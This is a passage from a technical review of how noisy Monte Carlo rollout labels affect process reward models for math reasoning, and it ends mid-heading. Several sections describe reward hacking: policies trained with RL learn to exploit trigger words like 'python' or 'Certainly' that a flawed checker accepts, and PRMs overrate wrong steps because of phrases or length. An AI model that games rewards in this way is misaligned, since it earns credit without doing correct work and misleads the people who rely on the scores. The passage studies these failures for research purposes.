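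A false positive is a wrong step that gets a positive label, and a false negative is a correct step that gets a negative one. With hard labels, more rollouts reduce false negatives but increase false positives. For example, a correct step on a difficult problem with $p = 0.1$ gets a negative label 43% of the time with eight rollouts and almost never with 64. Counting successes can't distinguish it from a wrong step that the completer repairs 10% of the time, because both have the same $p$. For the wrong step, going from eight rollouts to 64 raises the chance of a false positive from 57% to 99.9%.

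### The case that variance is the main problem

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Low-Cost Variance Reduction*, argue that label error comes mainly from variance. They want the PRM to predict step value, and the soft label is an unbiased estimate of that value. They also prove that no other unbiased estimator based on the same $N$ outcomes has lower variance. This follows from the Cramér–Rao bound. Each outcome carries limited information about $p$, so no unbiased estimator can have a variance below $p(1-p)/N$, which is the variance of the soft label. Improving on the soft label without more rollouts requires other information.

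Sun and colleagues take that information from the rollouts of the next step, which the labelling procedure has already produced. The value of a prefix is the average value of the prefixes one step longer, weighted by how often the policy writes each of them. The next step's soft label is therefore also an unbiased estimate of the current step's value, though a noisier one. Their method, ComMCS, takes a weighted average of the two labels $\hat V_n$ and $\hat V_{n+1}$:

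$$\tilde V_n = c\,\hat V_n + (1-c)\,\hat V_{n+1}$$

Given the current prefix, the two sets of rollouts are independent, so the variance of the average is

$$c^2\,\frac{V_n(1-V_n)}{N} + (1-c)^2\left(\frac{\mathbb{E}[V_{n+1}(1-V_{n+1})]}{N} + \text{Var}[V_{n+1}]\right)$$

The final term accounts for uncertainty about which step the policy will generate next. Suppose the current value is 0.5 and the next step moves it to 0.3 or 0.7 with equal probability. With eight rollouts per step, the current label has a variance of 0.031 and the next label 0.066. Averaging the two labels, with a weight of 0.68 on the current one, reduces the variance to 0.021. The current label alone would need about 12 rollouts to reach that variance. The saving is smaller in the simulation by Sun and colleagues, where eight rollouts match the variance of about ten.

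The true variances are unknown, so the PRM predicts how widely the next step's value might vary. The method tries several weights and keeps the original label if none of them lowers the estimated variance. The average is unbiased only if the next step comes from the same policy as the rollouts. Averaging can also make an individual label worse. In the pencil solution from an earlier section, the completer succeeded in 75% of rollouts after the correct step 2 and in 12.5% after the bad subtraction in step 3. With a weight of 0.9 on step 2's own estimate, its label falls to 0.69 because of a mistake that comes after it. Other solutions with the same opening should offset this, but only if the dataset contains enough of them.

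The experiments used 180,000 solutions with eight rollouts per step. A PRM built on DeepSeekMath-7B selected right answers to 25.8% of the MATH-500 problems from 32 samples each, compared with 23.6% without the variance reduction, a difference of 11 problems. A PRM built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 29.0% with or without it. Averaged over five sample sizes from 8 to 128, the gains on MATH-500 were 1.4 points for the DeepSeek model and 0.3 for the Qwen model. A fixed weight of 0.9 also reached 25.8% with 32 samples, so the adaptive weights didn't improve the result there, though they helped slightly with more samples.

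*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* addresses the same error by training on the count of successes instead of the share. The PRM predicts a Beta distribution over the step value, with a mean $\mu$ that serves as the score and a concentration $\kappa$ that expresses confidence. With $\alpha = \mu\kappa$ and $\beta = (1-\mu)\kappa$, training maximises the probability of the observed count:

$$\Pr(K \mid N, \alpha, \beta) = \binom{N}{K}\frac{B(K+\alpha,\; N-K+\beta)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}$$

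where $B$ is the Beta function. A confident prediction far from the observed share gets a large loss, and a tentative one gets a smaller loss. On problems that include images, the new PRMs selected right answers from 16 candidates more often than standard PRMs did. The average gain was between 1.3 and 3.4 points, depending on the base model. Some of this may come from the selection rule, which also penalised solutions with many uncertain steps. The paper describes the PRM's ability to detect wrong steps as preserved rather than improved. That is what one would expect if sampling noise mainly hurts forecasts of success.

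Neither paper checked its labels against human judgements of the steps. Their results show that less sampling noise can make a PRM somewhat better at choosing answers, but they don't establish that noise is the main reason labels don't match whether a step is correct.

### Comparing labels with human judgements

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, made that comparison on steps from the PRM800K test set, using rollouts from seven Qwen2.5 models. The resulting hard labels agreed with the human labels on only 61.0% to 66.5% of steps. Agreement was 63.1% for the largest model, which has 32 billion parameters, and 65.5% for a mathematics model with 1.5 billion. Varying the number of rollouts didn't eliminate the disagreement either. Agreement was 86% in Math-Shepherd's audit, but that audit used easier grade-school problems.

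*SCAN* examines where such errors fall, using solutions from ProcessBench, where human annotators marked the first error. Four completers each ran eight rollouts from each step, and the first step with no successful rollout was taken as the predicted first error. Each completer also attempted every question 16 times from scratch. The paper calls the share of correct attempts the completer's self-confidence.

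Labels that placed the error too early usually came from questions on which the completer had low self-confidence and failed even when given a correct prefix. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, labels that placed the error too late were concentrated on questions the model usually solved, since a model that can solve a problem can often correct a mistake in the prefix. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is weaker at math, the late labels were spread more evenly. On questions with high self-confidence, labels were usually close to the true error but tended to be slightly late.

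*SCAN* reports that 56.2% of labels are noisy for the Llama model and 51.8% for the Qwen model. Chance may explain some of the early predictions, because a correct step with a 10% success rate often fails all eight rollouts. More rollouts would correct those hard labels but make the late predictions worse.

### Adjusting for the difficulty of the question

The remedy in *SCAN* starts by dropping questions that the completer rarely solves. For the rest, it treats every right-answer solution as fully correct and runs rollouts only on wrong-answer solutions. It then adjusts the labels near the predicted error. If $c_t$ is the share of successful rollouts after step $t$ and $SC$ is the completer's self-confidence on the question, the adjusted label is

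$$\hat y_t = \min\left(\frac{c_t}{SC},\; 1\right)$$

This applies from two steps before the predicted error onwards. Earlier steps keep their hard label of 1. In the pencil solution, the completer solved the bare question in five of eight attempts, so $SC$ is 0.625, and the hard labels put the first error at step 4. The adjustment gives:

| Prefix | Share of successes | Hard label | Adjusted label | Prefix correct? |
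|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to step 1 | 0.625 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Up to step 2 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Up to step 3 | 0.125 | 1 | 0.2 | No |
| Up to step 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

The bad subtraction in step 3 now has a low label, and the correct steps before it keep a label of 1. Like the progress rewards of Setlur and colleagues, the division compares a step with an earlier starting point. The division works less well when the completer seldom solves the question. With a self-confidence of 0.125, a wrong step with one success in eight rollouts would get a label of 1, which is a good reason to drop such questions.

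With these changes, the share of noisy labels on ProcessBench fell to 19.1% for the Llama model and 29.4% for the Qwen model. Part of that drop probably comes from leaving out hard questions rather than from correcting labels.

The abstract of *SCAN* reports a rise in ProcessBench F1 from 19.9 to 59.1, which overstates the effect of cleaning the labels. The 19.9 is the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct before any PRM training, when prompted to find the errors itself. A fairer comparison is between two PRMs, each trained on 100,000 solutions using rollout labels combined with a judge model, where only one had its labels cleaned. Cleaning raised F1 from 52.5 to 60.8 and best-of-8 accuracy from 69.0% to 70.3%.

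The PRM that reached 59.1 beat one trained on PRM800K's human labels, which scored 56.5. Its advantage came from the easier subsets. It led 80.9 to 68.2 on GSM8K but trailed 45.9 to 50.7 on OlympiadBench, where it accepted only 47.8% of the sound solutions. The PRM trained on human labels accepted 87.3% of them. The cleaning evidently left false negatives on hard problems, perhaps because the training data had so few hard questions.

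Han, Buntine and Shareghi (2026), in *Uncertainty-Based Methods for Automated Process Reward Data Construction and Output Aggregation*, also use the bare question as a reference point. For each step they test, the completer keeps generating rollouts until it has enough successes or reaches a limit, so steps with rare successes get more rollouts. They then compute a weighted success share:

$$\text{score}(s) = \frac{\sum_{\text{correct rollouts}} \log \text{PPL}}{\sum_{\text{all rollouts}} \log \text{PPL}}$$

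PPL is a rollout's perplexity, which is high when the completer gave its own text a low probability. If all rollouts had the same perplexity, the score would be the share of successes. A step counts as wrong if its score is lower than the score of the question alone. This lowers the threshold for harder questions and reduces sampling error where it would otherwise cause the most trouble.

The procedure also creates false positives because it first tests the steps where the model's uncertainty jumped the most, instead of looking for the first error. Once it finds a step below the threshold, it labels every earlier step correct. If the uncertainty in the pencil solution jumped most at step 4, the bad subtraction in step 3 would get a positive label.

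Like *SCAN*, Han and colleagues label every step correct when the solution's final answer is right. Their questions come from MATH, where ProcessBench's annotators found a wrong step in 18.8% of solutions with right answers. They select the solutions about which the model was least certain, so the share in their data may well be higher. *SCAN* lists these hidden errors among its limitations, as a kind of noise that Monte Carlo estimation cannot handle.

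### Removing rollouts that repair the step

Xie and colleagues use a judge model to check whether each rollout that reaches the right answer explicitly corrects the step being labelled. If it does, the rollout counts as a failure for that step. In the pencil solution, the one rollout that repaired the bad subtraction would count as a failure, and the hard labels would then locate the first error correctly.

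With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as both completer and judge, agreement with the human labels rose from 61.0% to 68.2%. It rose less, from 66.5% to 69.3%, with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, the completer that labelled the training data. The filter misses rollouts in which the completer ignores a wrong step or recalls the answer from memory, because they contain no explicit correction. It also doesn't help when the completer fails to reach the right answer from a correct step.

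To deal with the remaining errors, Xie and colleagues let the PRM revise its own training labels. They train it on the filtered data and have it score every training step. If the score $r_t$ differs from the current label $y_t$ by more than a threshold $\delta$, it replaces the label:

$$y_t^{\text{new}} = \begin{cases} r_t & \text{if } |r_t - y_t| > \delta \\ y_t & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

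They then train the PRM on the revised labels and repeat the process, lowering the threshold from 0.3 to 0.2 and then 0.1. Suppose all eight rollouts fail after a correct line of algebra, and it gets a label of 0. If the PRM has seen many similar lines with positive labels, it may score this one 0.8. The label then becomes 0.8, which is much closer to the truth.

This works if the PRM's disagreements with the labels mostly come from label errors. Xie and colleagues justify this assumption by saying that little noise remains after filtering, but their own comparison still shows disagreement with human annotators on about three steps in ten. Averaging over similar steps can correct random errors. But if the completer usually repairs a certain kind of mistake, the PRM will learn to score it as correct and leave those labels unchanged.

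The team trained three 7-billion-parameter PRMs, starting from the same 128,000 solutions:

| Training labels | ProcessBench F1 | F1 on OlympiadBench | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 30.4 | 20.6 | 71.5% |
| After the reflection filter | 44.3 | 28.8 | 74.7% |
| After filter and relabelling | 57.4 | 44.1 | 75.9% |

The underlying accuracies give an F1 of about 47 for the filtered PRM instead of 44.3, but the order stays the same. The PRMs improved without more solutions or rollouts, which is strong evidence that label errors limit how well a PRM can locate mistakes. Relabelling contributed about as much as the filter, suggesting that many of the remaining errors did average out.

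The benefit for choosing answers is less impressive, since the final PRM scored almost the same as majority voting over the same eight solutions (75.8%). The PRM trained on the original labels did worse than a single greedy-decoded solution, which scored 72.7%.

### Labels that rest on one or two successes

A hard label is 1 whether one rollout succeeded or all of them did. In *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied how far to trust positive labels based on few successful rollouts. Their data has 3.17 million steps, each with 16 rollouts, from solutions to problems with images.

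They assume that step values across the dataset follow a Beta distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$. After $k$ successes in $N$ rollouts, Bayes' rule gives an updated distribution for the value $r$ of that particular step:

$$r \mid K = k \;\sim\; \text{Beta}(a+k,\; b+N-k)$$

They call a positive label unreliable if $r$ is below some cut-off $\tau$, and prove that each additional success makes this less likely. For example, if the cut-off is 0.25 and all step values are equally likely beforehand ($a = b = 1$), the probability that a positive label from 16 rollouts is unreliable is 95% if one rollout succeeds, 43% if four succeed and about 1% if eight succeed.

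Requiring more successful rollouts before a step counts as correct made the PRM worse. With InternVL2.5-8B as the base model, F1 on a human-annotated benchmark fell from 65.1 with one required success to 64.3 with two and 63.0 with three. Soft labels gave 61.5. A second base model showed the same pattern, as did the Qwen team's threshold experiment on text problems. The likely cause in each case is that a stricter rule rejects correct steps on hard problems.

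Li and colleagues instead choose which solutions to train on. Their score favours solutions that contain both positive and negative steps and whose positive steps have many successes:

$$\text{BIS} = \left(q(1-q) + 0.05\right) R$$

Here $q$ is the share of steps with a positive label, and $R$ is the average share of rollouts from those steps that succeeded. The pencil solution has three positive labels out of five and an $R$ of 0.5, so it scores 0.145. A solution in which every rollout from every step succeeded scores only 0.05, because it contains no negative example.

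Training on the best-scoring 10% of the data gave an F1 of 65.5, slightly higher than training on the whole dataset and 2.6 points higher than training on a random 10%. At 25% of the data, choosing solutions by $R$ alone gave a lower F1 than choosing them at random (62.8 against 63.4). Avoiding doubtful positives therefore helps only if the training set still contains enough clear errors.

### How much error more rollouts remove

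One can settle much of the dispute by splitting the error of a soft label into two parts. Let $z$ be 1 if the step is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The average squared difference between the label and correctness is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{K}{N} - z\right)^2\right] = \frac{p(1-p)}{N} + (p-z)^2$$

The term $p(1-p)/N$ is the sampling variance, which shrinks as $N$ grows. The term $(p-z)^2$ is the target mismatch, and it does not contain $N$. Four invented steps show how different the balance can be:

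| Step | Value p | Sampling variance, N = 8 | Target mismatch | Hard label with very many rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, easy problem | 0.95 | 0.006 | 0.003 | 1 (right) |
| Correct, hard problem | 0.10 | 0.011 | 0.810 | 1 (right) |
| Wrong, rarely repaired | 0.05 | 0.006 | 0.003 | 1 (wrong) |
| Wrong, usually repaired | 0.875 | 0.014 | 0.766 | 1 (wrong) |

For a correct step, sampling variance is the larger part of the error only if $p$ exceeds $N/(N+1)$, which is 0.89 for eight rollouts. For a wrong step, again with eight rollouts, $p$ has to be below 0.11. Sampling variance is therefore the larger part only when the completer almost always succeeds from correct steps or almost always fails from wrong ones, and in those cases the labels are already nearly correct.

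Sun and colleagues are right that soft labels are unbiased for step value, which leaves variance as the error to reduce. Xie and colleagues are right that the same labels are biased for step correctness, and this bias matters much more than the variance on hard problems and on mistakes that are easy to repair. Extra rollouts remove the variance in soft labels but not the bias, and they remove false negatives in hard labels but add false positives. Training on many similar steps also lets a PRM average out some of the variance, but the PRM still learns the bias, along with any features of the text that happen to occur with it.

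### The completer's value and the policy's value

Even a developer who wants step values can get the wrong ones, because the labels measure the completer's chance of success and the policy may be weaker or stronger. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, separate this problem from ordinary prediction error. For a PRM score $r$, a completer $c$ and a policy $\pi$:

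$$r - V_\pi = (r - V_c) + (V_c - V_\pi)$$

If the completer succeeds from a step 70% of the time and the policy succeeds 40% of the time, a PRM that perfectly predicts the completer's success rate still overestimates the policy's by 30 percentage points.

Qiao and colleagues measured both parts with a PRM for problems with images. The PRM's errors centred on zero when the solutions resembled its training data and the same policy supplied the rollouts. The errors were much larger on a geometry dataset left out of training. When a 2-billion-parameter model instead generated 16 continuations from each step, the PRM's scores were systematically too high, and more so on an unfamiliar benchmark.

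Their correction uses several PRMs and gives more weight to those that best predict the observed counts. It then multiplies each PRM's weight by $\exp(-r/\beta)$, where $r$ is that PRM's score, so lower scores count for more. If three equally reliable PRMs score a step 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, and $\beta$ is 0.5, the combined score is 0.65 instead of 0.70. This adjustment helps when the policy is weaker than the completer. With a stronger policy, scores that were already too low would fall further. Running the rollouts with the policy itself would remove the gap between policy and completer more directly, but the gap would return as training changed the policy.

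### The costs of false positives and false negatives

False positives and false negatives cause different harm once a PRM has learned them. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) argues that false negatives mainly slow search, because the PRM rejects useful steps, while false positives can reward wrong reasoning and mislead the policy. It also proves that in best-of-N, the false-positive rate limits how reliable the selected solution can be, however many samples the policy generates.

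A simplified PRM that only accepts or rejects whole solutions shows why. Suppose 30% of the policy's solutions are right, and the PRM accepts 90% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. The share of right solutions among those it accepts is

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.9}{0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.1} = 79\%$$

More samples yield more accepted solutions but do not change the share of them that are right. If the PRM accepted only 2% of the wrong solutions, that share would be 95%. With no false positives it would be 100%, and false negatives would only increase the number of samples needed. But if there are any false positives, false negatives also lower the share in this model. If the PRM accepted 45% of the right solutions and still 10% of the wrong ones, the share would fall to 66%.

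It is risky to judge a labelling method by a single accuracy figure. In the threshold experiments, the lenient hard rule was best for locating errors despite its false positives. Those false positives may do more harm in reinforcement learning, where a policy can learn to exploit them.

The experiments on cleaner labels do not test this, because none of them involved training a policy against the resulting PRM. Sun and colleagues used their PRMs for best-of-N and beam search, while *SCAN*, Xie and colleagues, and Li and colleagues tested theirs on locating errors and on best-of-N. Xie and colleagues say they did not train a policy because they had limited compute.

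## How label errors become spurious correlations in the reward model

Label errors may only make a PRM's scores less precise, or they may teach it to prefer the wrong steps, depending largely on whether the errors are related to the text. A PRM can average out random errors. But if errors are more common in steps with a certain phrase, length or topic, the average is wrong too, and the PRM learns to reward that feature.

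### Random flips preserve the ranking

Imagine flipping each step's label with probability $e$, whatever the step contains. Let $\eta(x)$ be the probability that a step with text $x$ is right. The share of positive labels among such steps is then

$$\Pr(\tilde y = 1 \mid x) = e + (1-2e)\,\eta(x)$$

A PRM trained with cross-entropy minimizes its expected loss by predicting this share. If $e$ is 0.2, a step that is right with probability 0.9 gets a score of 0.74, and one that is right with probability 0.1 gets 0.26. The scores move towards 0.5, but the better step still ranks higher as long as $e$ is below 0.5.

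The ranking also stays the same if wrong steps have their labels flipped more often than right ones. With flip rates of 50% for wrong steps and 10% for right ones, the same two steps score 0.86 and 0.54. Best-of-N would still choose correctly, but a pass threshold of 0.5 would accept both.

*Label Noise* (2024) calls the first kind of error symmetric noise, the second label-dependent noise, and errors that also depend on the text instance-dependent noise. Experiments support the optimistic view of symmetric noise. In *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022), the accuracy of image classifiers fell very slowly until the labels carried almost no information, which with two classes happens when close to half are flipped. But the guarantee doesn't cover every kind of model. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) recounts a proof that symmetric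 noise can reduce some linear classifiers to random guessing. This is probably a minor worry for PRMs, which are far more flexible than linear classifiers.

Random errors in the reward can still hurt a policy. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment that flipped the outcome rewards for 40% of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without the flips, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were flipped.

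### Errors that depend on the text

The following numbers are invented. A dataset contains 1,000 wrong steps, and half of them include the phrase "let me check this". The phrase prompts the completer to recheck the work, so it recovers in 30% of rollouts. Without the phrase, it recovers in 2%. With eight rollouts, the hard-label formula from the previous section gives:

| Wrong steps | Number | Step value | Positive hard labels |
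|---|---|---|---|
| With the phrase | 500 | 0.30 | 94% |
| Without the phrase | 500 | 0.02 | 15% |

A PRM that can't detect the errors will learn to score these steps 0.94 and 0.15. The rule "positive if the phrase is present" matches about 90% of the labels, although every step is wrong. *RRM* (2024) makes the same point about reward models trained on pairs of answers. If 80% of the preferred answers are longer, a model can be 80% accurate just by counting tokens.

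A PRM that fits these labels must give most wrong steps with the phrase a high score, even if it can detect the errors. It may even rank them above right steps. On a hard problem, a right step from which the completer succeeds 10% of the time gets a positive label 57% of the time, compared with 94% for a wrong step with the phrase. Random label flips at a rate below 50% cannot reverse the order like this.

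With 64 rollouts, the shares of positive labels rise to almost 100% and 73%. The gap narrows only because most wrong steps now get a positive label. Soft labels still average 0.30 and 0.02, regardless of the number of rollouts. These labels are accurate as predictions of the completer's success, since the phrase does help the completer. The correlation between the phrase and the score becomes spurious when people use the score to judge correctness, or to predict the success of a policy that writes the phrase without checking anything.

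More data of the same kind doesn't help either. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (Im and Grigas, 2023) proves that when errors depend on the text, no learner can guarantee an excess error below a constant proportional to the average noise rate. The paper concludes that learning from noisy samples is impossible without clean samples or strong assumptions about the data. Human annotators or a good judge model could supply the clean samples.

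Monte Carlo label errors depend on at least one feature of the text, the difficulty of the problem. *SCAN* found the labels too harsh on hard problems and, for one completer, too lenient on easy ones. A PRM could therefore learn to raise its scores on problems that look easy and lower them on those that look hard. It is much less certain whether particular phrases have a similar effect on real labels.

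### Why selection makes it worse

Choosing the highest-scored candidate favours candidates whose scores are too high, even when scoring errors are random. If all candidates are equally good and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, the winner's score is too high by 0.14 on average with eight candidates and 0.23 with 64. This does little harm if the errors are unrelated to anything else, but an error tied to a phrase biases every selection in the same direction.

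Suppose each solution is a single step and, on a hard problem, 30% of the policy's solutions are right and lack the phrase, 5% are wrong and contain it, and 65% are wrong and lack it. The PRM from the example scores these 0.57, 0.94 and 0.15, respectively, so best-of-N selects a right solution only if at least one candidate is right and none contains the phrase. The probability of this is $0.95^N - 0.65^N$. A PRM trained on randomly flipped labels, and so still ranking right solutions first, succeeds with probability $1 - 0.7^N$.

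| Candidates | Random label errors | Errors tied to the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 4 | 76% | 64% |
| 8 | 94% | 63% |
| 16 | 99.7% | 44% |
| 64 | over 99.9% | 4% |

The phrase occurs in only one solution in twenty, so it would barely affect the PRM's average accuracy on a fixed test set. But with 64 candidates, it almost always determines which one is selected. Beam search selects among candidates repeatedly within one solution, which gives the phrase more chances to affect the result.

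### What happens when a word triggers the reward

Reinforcement learning also favours overrated text, because it makes highly rewarded solutions more likely. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested this using an outcome reward with controlled errors. Two small models attempted sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, and a program checked the answers. With an exact checker, the models' accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%.

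Moderate random errors mostly delayed learning, but final accuracy fell when the checker also accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model opened its answers with it and still did mostly correct arithmetic. Accuracy stalled because nearly every answer earned a reward, which left little signal to learn from. When the word was "python", the model wrote Python-like code followed by an invented output. *Checking the Checkers* reports final accuracy of 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% for the exact checker.

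Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with what they call the conditional advantage. For a trigger $t$, let $S_t$ be the outputs that contain it and $A^*(y)$ the advantage that output $y$ would get from an exact checker:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

A positive value means that outputs with the trigger are right more often than other answers to the same questions. Common triggers tended to cause a plateau if their value was positive and a collapse if it was negative. Rare triggers with a negative value usually became rarer and did no harm.

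The checker's initial error rate was a poor predictor of how much its errors harmed training. In one test, the checker accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the right one, and accuracy plateaued. When it accepted wrong answers on only one side of the right one, it made fewer errors at the start but led to worse results, probably because training pushed the model's answers consistently too high or too low.

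A phrase that a PRM overrates could work the same way, but these experiments involved no PRM, and the researchers chose errors that were easy to trigger. Naturally occurring errors can be harder to exploit. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, the policy did not learn to produce more of the wrong programs that its flawed test suite accepted.

### Causal Reward Adjustment

*Causal Reward Adjustment* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that features unrelated to correctness cause existing PRMs to overrate wrong steps. In one example, the PRM gave a score of 0.973 to a step that requires 5 ≤ x ≤ −5, which no number satisfies, and the search went on to reach a wrong answer.

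They describe the problem with a causal graph. $X$ is the reasoning, $Y$ is its correctness label and $Z$ is a feature such as style or step length. Arrows run from $X$ to $Y$, from $Z$ to $X$ and from $Z$ to $Y$. The last arrow represents human annotators or automatic methods that give higher labels to steps with the feature. Because $Z$ affects both the text and the label, it is a confounder, and it creates a link between them that does not come from correctness. An ordinary PRM learns the average label for a text:

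$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X] = \sum_z \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X, Z=z]\,\Pr(Z=z \mid X)$$

The backdoor adjustment, a standard formula in causal inference, replaces the last factor with the feature's overall frequency:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \text{do}(X)] = \sum_z \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X, Z=z]\,\Pr(Z=z)$$

The adjusted score effectively averages over versions of the step with and without the feature. If both versions get equal weight, each wrong step in the phrase example scores about 0.55, whether or not it contains the phrase.

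Song and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on a PRM's internal activations to find the features inside it. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a network's activations as a longer list of numbers, most of which should be zero, in the hope that each number tracks one recognisable feature. The training data contained 18,000 solutions with more than 190,000 steps. They labelled steps by hand as reward hacking if they were mathematically wrong but had high scores, and as normal otherwise. They then selected the features whose average activation differed most clearly between the two groups. To adjust a score, they set these features to a range of values, ran the rest of the PRM each time and averaged the results.

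The team tested the method with beam search at a width of four. Each cell gives the percentage of problems solved before and after the adjustment:

| Policy | PRM | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Math-Shepherd | 40.1 → 43.7 | 55.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 46.6 → 48.6 | 60.9 → 62.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Math-Shepherd | 77.0 → 80.3 | 96.8 → 97.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 78.1 → 80.6 | 96.5 → 97.0 |
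| Llama-3.2-3B | Math-Shepherd | 48.3 → 51.7 | 78.1 → 80.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 53.9 → 56.4 | 80.1 → 82.1 |

Accuracy rose in every case, by an average of 2.9 points on MATH and 1.6 on GSM8K. The adjustment lowered the scores of reward-hacking steps by about 0.04 on average and hardly changed those of normal steps. Adjusting randomly chosen features had almost no effect on the scores of either kind of step. This is decent evidence that the selected features contribute to overrated steps, though a drop of 0.04 leaves most of the overrating in place.

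### Problems with the causal explanation

The theory assumes that the feature is present half the time, while the method uses the observed distribution of activations. This mismatch is the lesser problem, because any fixed weights remove the feature's direct advantage. A bigger problem arises in the extreme case that Song and colleagues use to explain reward hacking, in which the label is close to 1 whenever the feature is present and close to 0 otherwise. The balanced adjustment then gives every step a score of about 0.5, which removes the bias along with any information about correctness.

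The graph also treats the text and the feature as separate variables, although a phrase is part of the text. A step can't both contain the phrase and lack it, so we can't estimate the average label for that case from the data. Changing the PRM's activations avoids this problem by measuring how its score depends on an internal feature, but it doesn't show how the original labels depended on that feature.

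The hand labels are another weak point. The "normal" group mixes right steps with wrong steps that got low scores, so a feature could stand out just because it is common in wrong steps. The preprint *Causal Reward Adjustment* (2025) attributes 49.5% of all error cases to reward hacking, but its two additional examples appear to be correct solutions. One correctly finds the distance between the foci of a hyperbola to be 2√5, but the accompanying text criticises a claim about perpendicular asymptotes that does not appear in the printed solution. The other reaches −256, which the text gives as the right answer. These may be mistakes in preparing the figure, but they make the labels harder to trust.

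Most importantly for the dispute about rollouts, the team blames annotation but did not vary it, since both PRMs were already trained. The adjustment raised MATH accuracy by an average of 3.4 points for the Math-Shepherd PRM, which was trained on unfiltered rollout labels, and by 2.3 points for the Qwen PRM, which was trained on filtered ones. A larger gain for the Math-Shepherd PRM would be expected if rollout errors were the cause, but the two PRMs also differ in their base models and training solutions, and the Math-Shepherd PRM had more room to improve.

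### Consistency as a shortcut

In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) looked for shortcuts by altering the reward model's input. They removed the question, the first half of the solution, the second half, or everything except the final answer. In other tests, they paired the solution with a different question or changed the numbers in the question. They measured how much each change shifted the score, using 32 solutions per question.

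Removing the question changed the scores least, while leaving only the final answer changed them most. Changing the numbers in the question had a larger effect than removing the question altogether. The team also used the altered inputs to choose among solutions. The table shows average accuracy on four benchmarks, with 16 candidates for the Skywork PRM and eight for the Llama models:

| What the reward model reads | Skywork PRM, 7B | Llama ORM, 8B | Llama PRM, 8B |
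|---|---|---|---|
| Question and full solution | 67.4 | 35.2 | 33.0 |
| Solution without the question | 67.2 | 32.2 | 31.1 |
| Second half of the solution removed | 64.5 | 32.6 | 29.7 |
| Solution with a different question | 64.7 | 24.0 | 23.2 |
| No reward model, one solution | 64.4 | 24.8 | 24.8 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models score solutions mainly on whether they are coherent and fit the question, rather than on how the answer follows from the problem. Such a model could overrate a coherent solution to a misread problem. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) later found a similar pattern. The average score from Qwen's PRM fell by 0.07 when the question was removed and by 0.85 when numbers were altered.

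However, part of this behaviour is reasonable. Solutions usually repeat the relevant numbers, so a careful human could also find many errors without seeing the question. Mismatched questions ruined the selection for both Llama models, so these models must use the question when they have it. The experiment shows that reward models can do a lot without the question, but it doesn't show that they fail to understand it.

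The results are also evidence against Monte Carlo labels being the cause of this shortcut. The Llama ORM learned from final answers alone, without step labels, and responded to the changes much as the PRM did.

### Longer steps

Length is easier to test because one can lengthen a step without changing its meaning. *CoLD* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lengthened steps by repeating text or having a language model write a wordier version, and the longer steps got higher scores. It then trained a second model to estimate how much of a score comes from length, and used that estimate to correct the score, along with a direct penalty for long steps.

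Three existing PRMs each chose among 16 solutions by Llama-3-70B to the MATH-500 problems:

| PRM | Length of chosen solutions | Accuracy | Length after correction | Accuracy after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 459 | 46.4% | 332 | 47.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 595 | 45.0% | 331 | 49.0% |
| EurusPRM-Stage1 | 547 | 49.0% | 282 | 50.6% |

The Math-Shepherd PRM chose the shortest solutions and gained least from the correction. If errors in rollout labels were the main cause of length bias, it would be expected to choose the longest and gain most. With Causal Reward Adjustment, by contrast, it gained more than the Qwen PRM. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the labels, since the PRMs differ in many other ways, but together they provide no consistent evidence that unfiltered rollout labels produce more spurious correlations.

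Length bias may not be universal either. When Tiwari and colleagues made steps wordier, the average scores of two PRMs fell by only 0.01 and 0.03.

### Shortcuts without label errors

A reward model can learn a shortcut even from labels that contain no bias. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) demonstrates this with a simulation in which the label depends only on the quality of an answer's content. A hidden variable makes good answers longer. The reward model receives the exact length but only a noisy measure of quality. It therefore uses length as extra evidence of quality, with a weight of about 0.53, so adding words to an answer could raise its reward.

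A PRM is in a similar position when it can't fully check a step. If correct steps in its training data tend to be longer or sound more confident, it can improve its predictions by rewarding length or confidence, even when every label is correct. A spurious correlation in a PRM trained on rollouts therefore doesn't by itself show that the rollouts caused it.

### Testing whether rollout errors are the cause

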